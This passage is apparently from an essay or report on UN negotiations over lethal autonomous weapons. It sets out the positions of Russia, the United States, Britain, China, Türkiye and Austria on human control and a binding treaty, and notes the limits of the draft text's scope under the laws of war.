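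Each position rests on a view of the danger. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could "significantly reduce" harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is close to Arkin's view, except that Arkin also supports a moratorium. Russia also wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States favours national guidelines too, and Reuters reports that it sought flexibility on human judgement. National guidelines can reduce accidents in a careful army, but relying on them means trusting that the government writing them is not planning a massacre.

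Britain and China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that others could accept. In 2023, Russell had found it puzzling that Britain opposed a treaty against weapons it said it would never use. He suspected that Britain defined "autonomous" so narrowly that it was giving up only weapons that might never exist. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, said in September that the experts' work should not lead to a binding treaty. Austria wanted a protocol as soon as possible and warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining differences.

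The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban both autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. This position addresses both dangers most directly. But the September text applies only to the laws of war, because the experts removed references to the rest of international law. Even a binding treaty with that scope would not cover a government that used drones to kill its own citizens in peacetime.
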